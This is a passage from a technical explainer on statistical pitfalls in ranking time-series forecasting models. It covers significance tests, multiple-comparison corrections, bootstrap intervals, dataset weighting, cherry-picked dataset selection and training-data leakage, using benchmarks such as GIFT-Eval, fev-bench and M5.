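The Wilcoxon test also assumes that the differences have a symmetric distribution, an assumption that forecast errors often violate. Suppose model A's error is 0.1 lower than model B's on 36 datasets and 0.9 higher on four. The two models have the same average error, but the Wilcoxon test gives a p-value below 0.001 in A's favour, and the sign test gives an even lower one. A significant result on such data shows that A wins more often, not that its average error is lower.

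Some authors test the difference on each dataset and count only the significant wins. Demšar argues against this with an example in which one algorithm beats another on all of 1,000 datasets, but never by a significant amount. Chance could not explain 1,000 wins in a row, even though it could explain any one of them.

### Correcting for many comparisons

Five models form ten pairs. If the models were all equivalent and the analyst tested each pair at the 5% level, the chance of at least one false positive would be well above 5%. Analysts therefore often apply the Holm correction. They sort the p-values and compare the smallest with 0.05 / 10, the next with 0.05 / 9 and so on, stopping at the first p-value that exceeds its threshold.

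This makes significance depend again on which models are in the pool, although the p-values do not. In the results that Ismail-Fawaz and colleagues publish for five time-series classifiers, the comparison of MultiROCKET with H-InceptionTime has a p-value of 0.0149, the seventh smallest of ten. Its threshold is 0.05 / 4 = 0.0125, so the difference is not significant. If the pool contained only these two classifiers and ROCKET, the same p-value would be the second smallest of three, its threshold would be 0.025, and the difference would be significant.

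To see how common such changes are, Ismail-Fawaz and colleagues took four classifiers and added every possible set of four others from the remaining 19. The 3,876 pools produced four different patterns of significance among the original four, and the most common pattern appeared in fewer than half of the pools.

Some researchers prefer to control the risk of error for each pair of models rather than for the whole study. If p-values are corrected for the whole study, an author can make a new model "not significantly worse" than the best one by adding more models, because each addition makes the correction stricter. A full correction would also have to count every variant that was tried and discarded, which nobody reports. These are good reasons to publish uncorrected p-values, but a reader who picks out the smallest of many should expect some to be low by chance.

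### Resampling the tasks

A confidence interval gives more information than a yes-or-no test because it shows which sizes of difference are consistent with the data. *fev-bench* computes its intervals with a paired bootstrap. Shchur and colleagues draw 100 tasks at random from the benchmark's 100, with replacement, so some tasks appear several times and others not at all. They keep all the models' errors on a task together, which preserves the shared difficulty. They then recalculate the win rate and skill score for each pair of models. They repeat this 1,000 times, and the middle 95% of the results form the interval.

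A model's advantage is unlikely to depend on the particular mix of tasks if the confidence interval for its pairwise win rate lies entirely above 50%, or if the interval for its skill score lies entirely above zero. On the benchmark's main measure for quantile forecasts, Chronos-2 was significantly ahead of every other model. TiRex and TimesFM 2.5 were too close to separate, and either could have come second with a different mix of tasks.

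We can work out the bootstrap for A and B in the small table by hand, because the mean difference in a resample depends only on how often dataset 4 appears.

| Appearances of dataset 4 | Probability | Mean of A minus B |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 31.6% | −0.10 |
| 1 | 42.2% | 0.275 |
| 2 | 21.1% | 0.65 |
| 3 | 4.7% | 1.025 |
| 4 | 0.4% | 1.40 |

The 95% bootstrap interval runs from −0.10 to 1.025. A has the lower mean error in the resamples that leave out dataset 4, which are almost a third of the total. The interval is narrower than the one from the t-test but not more precise, because the bootstrap can only reuse the datasets it has and tends to understate the uncertainty when there are very few.

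### Tasks that share a dataset

A bootstrap that draws tasks one at a time treats them as independent. In GIFT-Eval, however, 21 datasets have three tasks each, which differ only in horizon, and the other 34 have one each. Tasks from the same dataset are correlated, so results on three of them contain less information than results from three unrelated datasets.

The effect on the standard error can be large. Suppose the difference between two models has the same variance on every task and a correlation of ρ between tasks from the same dataset. The variance of the mean over the 97 tasks is then larger than it would be with independent tasks by a factor of

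(97 + 126ρ) / 97

With a correlation of 0.5, the standard error is 28% larger than if the tasks were independent. If the three horizons always gave the same difference, the standard error would be 52% larger, and the 97 tasks would give only as much precision as about 42 independent ones.

Wen and colleagues deal with this by resampling whole clusters, each containing all the tasks from one dataset at one sampling frequency, such as hourly or daily. They draw clusters with one forecast horizon separately from clusters with three, so every resample has the same mix of the two as the benchmark. For each of 10,000 resamples, they calculate the ratio of two models' geometric mean errors.

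They compared two versions of their own model with three leading ones. The zero-shot version was not trained on any data from the test datasets. The extended version's training data overlapped with 23 of GIFT-Eval's tasks but with none of TIME's 98. They tested the extended version this way only on TIME, because its results on the separate GIFT-Eval tasks were not available. The table shows the MASE ratios with their 95% intervals. A ratio below 1 means the model named first had the lower MASE.

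| Comparison | GIFT-Eval | TIME |
|---|---|---|
| Zero-shot / Chronos-2 | 1.013 (0.987 to 1.041) | 1.014 (0.997 to 1.032) |
| Zero-shot / TimesFM 2.5 | 1.003 (0.977 to 1.032) | 1.004 (0.987 to 1.021) |
| Zero-shot / Timer-S1 | 1.020 (0.982 to 1.062) | 0.956 (0.916 to 0.990) |
| Extended / zero-shot | – | 0.986 (0.975 to 0.995) |
| Extended / Chronos-2 | – | 1.000 (0.986 to 1.016) |
| Extended / TimesFM 2.5 | – | 0.990 (0.976 to 1.005) |
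| Extended / Timer-S1 | – | 0.943 (0.905 to 0.975) |

None of the gaps on GIFT-Eval remained statistically significant. On TIME, both versions remained significantly ahead of Timer-S1, and the extended version remained significantly ahead of the zero-shot one. The same three gaps remained significant on quantile forecasts, as did a 1.9% advantage of the extended version over TimesFM 2.5.

Two gaps of similar size can differ in statistical significance. On TIME, the zero-shot version was 1.4% behind Chronos-2 and about as far behind the extended version, but only the gap to the extended version was significant. The zero-shot and extended versions share a design and most of their training data, so they probably tend to succeed and fail on the same tasks. The difference between their scores would then vary less from task to task, which would narrow the confidence interval.

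Each model's own standard deviation would be a misleading guide to the uncertainty in the difference between them. On GIFT-Eval, the relative MASE has a standard deviation across tasks of 0.202 for the zero-shot version and 0.179 for Chronos-2. Treating the two sets of errors as unrelated would give a 95% interval for the difference of about ±7.6% of the average error. The paired interval is about ±2.7%, even though it allows for related tasks.

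The intervals still don't include the uncertainty from retraining, and Wen and colleagues did not adjust them for the number of comparisons. Seven of the 20 intervals across both error measures exclude a ratio of 1, whereas about one would do so by chance if no models differed.

Clusters can also be related. The same data at two sampling frequencies form two clusters in this method and two tasks in *fev-bench*, which includes the M5 sales as daily, weekly and monthly series. Shchur and colleagues' intervals are therefore probably somewhat too narrow. No resampling method can show whether the chosen datasets represent the ones a user cares about.

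### Differences too small to matter

With enough data, almost any difference becomes significant. M5 has 30,490 item series. If they were independent, a model would pass the sign test by winning on 50.6% of them. A mean difference in MASE of 0.0023 would also be significant if the paired differences had a standard deviation of 0.2. For a model with a MASE of 0.8, that is a 0.3% improvement. But the series share stores, holidays and weather, so treating them as independent understates the uncertainty.

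A p-value therefore doesn't measure how large a difference is, and two models aren't necessarily equal when the p-value is high. On GIFT-Eval, the difference between the zero-shot version and Timer-S1 is not statistically significant, but the confidence interval for the zero-shot version's errors runs from 1.8% lower than Timer-S1's to 6.2% higher.

An analyst can judge whether a difference matters by setting a margin of practical equivalence before looking at the results, then comparing the whole confidence interval with that margin. Suppose a company would not switch models for a change in error of less than 2%. On TIME, the interval for the extended version against Chronos-2 lies entirely within that margin, so the company can treat the two as equivalent. The interval against Timer-S1 lies entirely outside it, so that advantage matters. The extended version is significantly better than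 the zero-shot version, but the improvement could be anywhere from 0.5% to 2.5%, so the company can't tell whether it is worth switching.

A Bayesian version of the signed-rank test includes such a margin. It gives the probability that each model is better by more than the margin, and the probability that they are practically equivalent. Ismail-Fawaz and colleagues report that Benavoli, Demšar and others proposed this test in 2017 to replace the Wilcoxon test, which Benavoli and Demšar had both recommended earlier. For ROCKET and InceptionTime on 108 classification datasets, the probabilities are 77.7% that ROCKET is better, 17.3% that they are equivalent and 5% that InceptionTime is better. The Wilcoxon test gives a p-value of 0.15 for the same pair, which many authors would report only as "no significant difference".

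## Which datasets are included and how much each one counts

Every average over datasets is a weighted sum. If a model's errors on n datasets are e₁, …, eₙ, its score is

w₁e₁ + … + wₙeₙ

where the weights add up to 1. A simple average sets each weight to 1/n, and leaving a dataset out sets its weight to zero. The same holds for a geometric mean, with logarithms in place of the errors.

### One vote per series, dataset, task or domain

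Suppose a benchmark contains 30,000 series of store sales and 100 series of hospital admissions. Model X has a mean MASE of 0.80 on the sales data and 1.10 on the hospital data. Model Y has 0.90 on both.

X wins if each series gets equal weight, because the hospital data then hardly count, but Y wins if each dataset gets equal weight. If the benchmark tests the sales data at three horizons, with the same errors at each, and gives every task equal weight, the sales data get three quarters of the total and X wins again. Averaging within each domain (retail and health) first gives the hospital data half the weight, however many tasks use the sales data.

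| One vote per | Weight of hospital data | Model X | Model Y | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Series | 0.3% | 0.801 | 0.900 | X |
| Dataset | 50% | 0.950 | 0.900 | Y |
| Task, with sales at three horizons | 25% | 0.875 | 0.900 | X |
| Domain | 50% | 0.950 | 0.900 | Y |

Y wins whenever the hospital data have more than a third of the weight. Averaging over series estimates the error on a series picked at random from the collection, while averaging over datasets treats each dataset as one example of the data a user might have. Giving every task equal weight is harder to justify when the number of horizons per dataset is arbitrary, because datasets with more horizons then count more.

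Dataset sizes are just as uneven in real benchmarks. The M5 sales data make up three of the 100 equally weighted tasks in *fev-bench*, so they have 3% of the weight. Each of the three tasks has 30,490 series, and weighting every series equally would raise their share to 72%, based on a count of the series in all 100 tasks.

GIFT-Eval is usually said to contain 55 datasets, but this counts the same data at two sampling frequencies as two datasets. Sikder and Pillutla count 28 underlying datasets, four of which supply eight tasks each. Those four make up 33% of the weight on the leaderboard, but would make up 14% if all 28 were weighted equally.

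As a check, Shchur and colleagues corrected for such an imbalance in their quantile results by weighting every domain equally. *fev-bench* has 26 energy tasks and only five on weather and air quality, so under equal weights each of those five counts about five times as much as an energy task. Among the 12 models in the check, the order by win rate stayed the same except that Chronos-Bolt moved just ahead of Moirai 2.0.

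Weighting six groups of sampling frequencies equally made more difference. It raised quarterly and yearly tasks from 9% to 17% of the total weight, and three pairs of adjacent models in the ranking swapped places. The largest change was between the neural network TFT and the statistical ensemble. TFT's win rate was 5.9 points higher than the ensemble's with equal task weights, but 7.2 points lower with equal frequency weights. The top four models kept their order under all three weightings.

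### Choosing datasets that make a model win

In the small table of models A, B and C, an author who reports the arithmetic mean over two datasets can make any of the three models win by choosing which two to include. A wins with datasets 2 and 3, B with 2 and 4, and C with 1 and 2. With three datasets, only B or C can win, and with all four, B wins.

Roque, Soares and colleagues (2024), in *Cherry-Picking in Time Series Forecasting*, did the same with real results. They compared seven classical methods and six neural networks. Their table lists 14 datasets, although the text says 13. The datasets range from single series of electricity transformer readings to the 48,000 monthly series of the M4 competition. They ranked the methods by sMAPE on selections of different numbers of datasets and, for each number, looked for the selections that favoured each method most.

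By choosing which four datasets to report, Roque and colleagues could present six of 13 methods (46%) as the best and ten (77%) as among the top three. With three datasets, the shares were 54% and 92%. With six, 77% of the methods could still reach the top three. Roque and colleagues estimate that going from three datasets to six reduces the risk of naming the wrong best method by about 40%. The papers they reviewed typically used three to six datasets.

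The neural networks Informer and TCN ranked anywhere from first to last depending on the dataset. Choosing datasets favourably could make Informer look like the best method on up to five datasets and TCN on up to six. Exponential smoothing was much steadier. It tied with the neural network NHITS for the best median rank and did badly on only one dataset, where it ranked twelfth.

These percentages show that a win on four datasets is weak evidence, because nearly half of these methods could have had one. They count a method as "best" if it ranks first on even one of the 1,001 possible selections of four datasets from 14, so they don't measure how often a random selection would produce the wrong winner, or how often authors choose datasets deliberately.

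A careful selection can also shift results. Shchur and colleagues offer a subset of 20 tasks meant to represent the full benchmark of 100. The ranking on the subset is similar overall, but TabPFN-TS rises from fourth to second on the MASE skill score, going from 0.4 points behind TimesFM 2.5 to 5 points ahead.

The kind of data can matter more than the number of datasets. *Rethinking Multimodal Time-Series Forecasting Evaluation* compares three ways of forecasting a series that comes with a text description: TimesFM 2.5 without the text, the language model Gemini 2.0 Flash with it, and Gemini writing code to revise TimesFM's forecast. The revised forecasts ranked first and TimesFM last on a benchmark with artificial texts, but the order was reversed on real series and texts. The artificial texts were so specific that a model could improve its forecast by following them like instructions.

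More datasets would make rankings more reliable, but it may be impractical to collect enough of them. Sikder and Pillutla estimate that GIFT-Eval can reliably detect differences in mean rank of 6.8 places or more, while adjacent models on the leaderboard are typically 0.91 places apart. Detecting a gap that small would take about 48 times as many datasets.

### Does the ranking repeat on other data?

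Armstrong and Collopy tested how well rankings of methods repeat across subsamples of the M-competition. They ranked 11 methods on five sets of 18 annual series, and 13 methods on five sets of about 20 quarterly series. The table shows the average correlation between the rankings from two sets.

| Error measure | 1 quarter ahead | 8 quarters ahead | 1 year ahead | 6 years ahead | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
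| Share of series on which the method beats the naive forecast | 0.60 | 0.59 | 0.82 | 0.78 | 0.70 |
| Median relative error | 0.39 | 0.43 | 0.79 | 0.72 | 0.58 |
| Geometric mean relative error | 0.38 | 0.17 | 0.81 | 0.74 | 0.53 |
| MAPE | 0.59 | 0.61 | 0.49 | 0.30 | 0.50 |
| Median absolute percentage error | 0.14 | 0.22 | 0.46 | 0.79 | 0.40 |
| Root mean squared error | 0.14 | −0.13 | 0.26 | 0.54 | 0.20 |

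Armstrong and Collopy's conclusion that relative errors are the most reliable holds for the annual data, but on the quarterly data MAPE gave more repeatable rankings than either the median or the geometric mean of the relative errors. The share of series on which a method beats the naive forecast was the most repeatable measure overall. But it ignores the size of the errors, and its ranking correlated at only 0.69 with the consensus of all six measures.

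Their estimate that RMSE needs 170 series to give as much certainty as MAPE does with 49 is less reliable than these correlations. It comes from a formula for the significance of a rank correlation r, r√(N − 1), in which they set N to the number of series, but N should be the number of items ranked, here 11 methods. Adding series would change r instead.

Hewamalage, Montero-Manso and colleagues (2021), in *A Look at the Evaluation Setup of the M5 Forecasting Competition*, asked the same question of a far larger dataset. They split the 30,490 item series at random into two halves, ranked the competition's leading entries on each half, and correlated the two rankings. They call the average correlation over 76 such splits "rank stability".

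The halves may agree less closely than the number of series suggests, because the competition also scored totals for stores, states and product groups, in 12 levels of equal weight. The top level contains only total sales, so that one series has a twelfth of the weight, about 30,000 times as much as an average item series. Within each level, the official score also weights series by their sales in dollars. The table shows the rank stability of the same scaled squared error, RMSSE, under three sets of weights.

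| Weights | Top 5 entries | Top 10 | Top 50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Official: equal levels, dollar sales within each level | 0.29 | 0.41 | 0.56 |
| Equal levels, equal series within each level | 0.58 | 0.52 | 0.70 |
| One vote per series | 1.00 | 0.96 | 0.99 |

A few totals largely determine the official score, so it behaves like a score from a small dataset. For the top 50 entries, its stability is 0.56, lower than at any of the 12 levels alone (0.60 to 0.93), which suggests that different entries do well at different levels.

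Weighting every series equally makes the ranking stable but gives almost no weight to the totals, which matter to a retailer's budget. In a version with only the top and bottom levels, Hewamalage and colleagues found that the ranking of the top 50 was nearly as stable when total sales had 5% of the weight as with the items alone. Total sales still counted about 1,500 times as much as an average item.

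Rankings were much less consistent over time. The official score's rankings of the top 50 entries in the first and last 14 days of the test period had a correlation of −0.14, compared with 0.74 for rankings on single items. The later days are also further from the forecast origin, so some of the change may come from entries that are better at short horizons than at long ones.

Even a stability of 1.00 between random halves is weak evidence that a ranking would hold for a different retailer, because both halves cover the same ten stores, holidays and weeks. A stable ranking can also be useless. Hewamalage and colleagues point out that ranking models alphabetically is perfectly stable. sMAPE had a stability of 1.00 on single items, but when they looked for the constant that minimized each entry's sMAPE when multiplied by its item forecasts, it was zero for every entry, so each would have scored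 better by forecasting no sales at all.

In *LiveHouse-TS* (2026), which scores 12 models on newly arriving data, the rankings also kept changing over four consecutive weeks. Some of these changes would occur by chance among models of similar accuracy.

### Failed runs and data seen in training

A model may lack a valid result on a task because it crashed, ran out of time or was trained on the task's data. The analyst can drop the task, flag the result or impute a replacement, and each choice affects the averages differently.

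Suppose model L has a relative error of 0.82 on three tasks and 0.5 on a fourth, which was in its training data. Model R has 0.80 on the first three and 1.0 on the fourth. A reference model that was not trained on the fourth task also has a relative error of 1.0 on it. R is better than L on all three tasks that are fair to both.

| Treatment of the fourth task | Skill score of L | Skill score of R |
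|---|---|---|
| Keep L's result, with or without a flag | 27.5% | 15.4% |
| Drop the task for L only | 18.0% | 15.4% |
| Drop the task for both | 18.0% | 20.0% |
| Give L the reference model's error | 13.8% | 15.4% |

Dropping the task for L alone still leaves L ahead, because R's score includes a hard task that L's does not. Dropping it for both is fair, but on a public leaderboard every new model with tainted results would mean dropping more tasks for everyone. Flagging tainted results lets readers filter them, as on GIFT-Eval, but doesn't correct any score.

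In *fev-bench*, Shchur and colleagues therefore impute a model's result on any dataset that its developers report training it on. They substitute the result of Chronos-Bolt, the strongest univariate model without any such overlap when the benchmark came out. This affects 28 of the 100 tasks for Moirai 2.0, ten for TimesFM 2.5, and eight each for Toto and FlowState. On those tasks the models tie with Chronos-Bolt by construction, which pulls their overall scores towards Chronos-Bolt's.

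If a model crashes on a task, the seasonal naive forecast replaces its result. This is a much worse replacement than Chronos-Bolt, which is used for tasks the model has trained on. Chronos-Bolt's errors are typically 39% lower than the seasonal naive forecast's, so each failed task usually raises a model's geometric mean error by about 0.5% more than a task it has trained on. Training overlap is treated more leniently because a harsher penalty would discourage developers from disclosing what they trained on.

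To check the effect of overlap, Shchur and colleagues left out Moirai 2.0, which overlapped with too many tasks, and dropped the ten tasks with reported overlap for any other model. The remaining 11 models stayed in the same order on both win rate and skill score. The skill score gap between TiRex and TimesFM 2.5 narrowed from 0.4 points to 0.1.

In one comparison, training data appear to change which model wins. *Rethinking Multimodal Time-Series Forecasting Evaluation* compares models on 120 series of Google search interest before and after June 2024, Gemini 2.0 Flash's knowledge cutoff. Before that date, Gemini had a lower MASE than TimesFM 2.5 (0.514 versus 0.563). Afterwards, Gemini's rose to 0.594 and TimesFM's only to 0.573. If the later period had simply been harder to forecast, TimesFM's error should have risen more than it did.

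All these remedies depend on knowing what data each model was trained on. Meyer, Kaltenpoth and colleagues (2025), in *Challenges and Requirements for Benchmarking Time Series Foundation Models*, traced the data used for 22 such models and found that only 6% of the datasets had not been used to train any of them. Dataset names don't reliably show overlap, because the same electricity data appear as "Electricity" in one collection and "ECL" in another. The training data for the original Chronos model include solar power output from every US state at five-minute and hourly intervals, while GIFT-Eval tests models on Alabama's output at intervals from ten minutes to a week.

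*fev-bench* counts an overlap between training and test data only if both have the same sampling frequency, so developers could train a model on hourly solar output and test it on daily totals of the same output without reporting any leakage. Meyer and colleagues also warn of indirect leakage, in which a model trained on some series affected by the COVID-19 pandemic has an advantage in forecasting other series from the same months, even if those were not in its training data.

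### What one average hides

A model with the best average can still be a poor choice for a particular dataset. Wen and colleagues ranked 14 models by MASE on each GIFT-Eval task. Chronos-2 had a median rank of third but came last on at least one task, while TimesFM 2.5 had a median rank of fifth and never ranked below eleventh.

Some of this variation depends on the type of task. Chronos-2 and TabPFN-TS can use covariates, which are related data such as planned promotions or weather forecasts. On the 42 tasks in *fev-bench* with covariates that change over time, TabPFN-TS has a skill score of 42.5% with them and 34.1% without them. Without covariates, its score over all 100 tasks would fall from 41.5% to about 38%, moving it from fourth place to eighth. Its position therefore depends heavily on how many such tasks the benchmark includes, and GIFT-Eval has none.

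The mix of forecast horizons also affects a model's average. *t0* (Meyer, Sole and colleagues, 2026) reports that the smaller version of its model ranks twelfth of 17 on GIFT-Eval's short-horizon tasks but sixth on the long ones. Because 55 of the 97 tasks have short horizons, an average over tasks mostly reflects the model's weaker short-horizon results.

*Beyond Model Ranking* (Feng, Yuan and colleagues, 2025) gives a sharper example with ETTh1, a dataset of hourly readings from an electricity transformer. At a horizon of 96 hours, five models have nearly equal mean squared errors, from 0.381 to 0.391, and PatchTST is last. At 720 hours, PatchTST is first with 0.465 and iTransformer is last with 0.700. The models also receive a longer history at the longer horizon, so the change may partly reflect how well each model uses the extra history.

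Feng and colleagues, who presented the work at a 2026 machine learning conference, also break results down by difficulty. For each test case, they split the history and the future that follows it into waves of different frequencies and measure how closely the two are related at each frequency. The part of the future with no linear relation to the history, plus the square of any shift in the mean, gives a reference error. The case's predictability is

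P = 1 − reference error / variance of the future values

with negative results set to zero. The reference error usually has a correlation of about 0.8 or more with the errors that models actually make, so it is a good guide to which cases are hard.

Among the 96-hour cases, TimesNet, a neural network, had lower errors on those that were hard to predict, while DLinear, a simple linear model, was competitive or better on the easy ones. Their overall errors, 0.389 and 0.383, don't show this difference. Predictability also changed over time within the same series, so a model's average error depends partly on how many hard periods the test data contain.

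The reference error is not a true limit on accuracy, because all five models had average errors below it at one of the four horizons on a related dataset with 15-minute readings. The formula also needs the future values, so an analyst can use it to explain past results but not to choose a model for tomorrow's forecast.

In *Evaluating time series foundation model claims*, Hyndman (2026) advises organizations to test models on their own data from rolling origins instead of relying on any leaderboard. He argues that a score averaged over many domains can hide wide variation on the kind of series a business needs to forecast, and that leakage makes public scores less reliable. He also recommends including well-tuned statistical methods in the comparison and weighing the cost of running each model.

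A test on an organization's own data gives all the weight to the data that matter to it, and private data are unlikely to be in a model's training set. But the test covers only one dataset, and rankings on one dataset can change quickly. The M5 rankings changed within four weeks, even with 30,490 item series. The test should therefore include forecast origins from different seasons. A company that forecasts both single items and totals should also score them separately.
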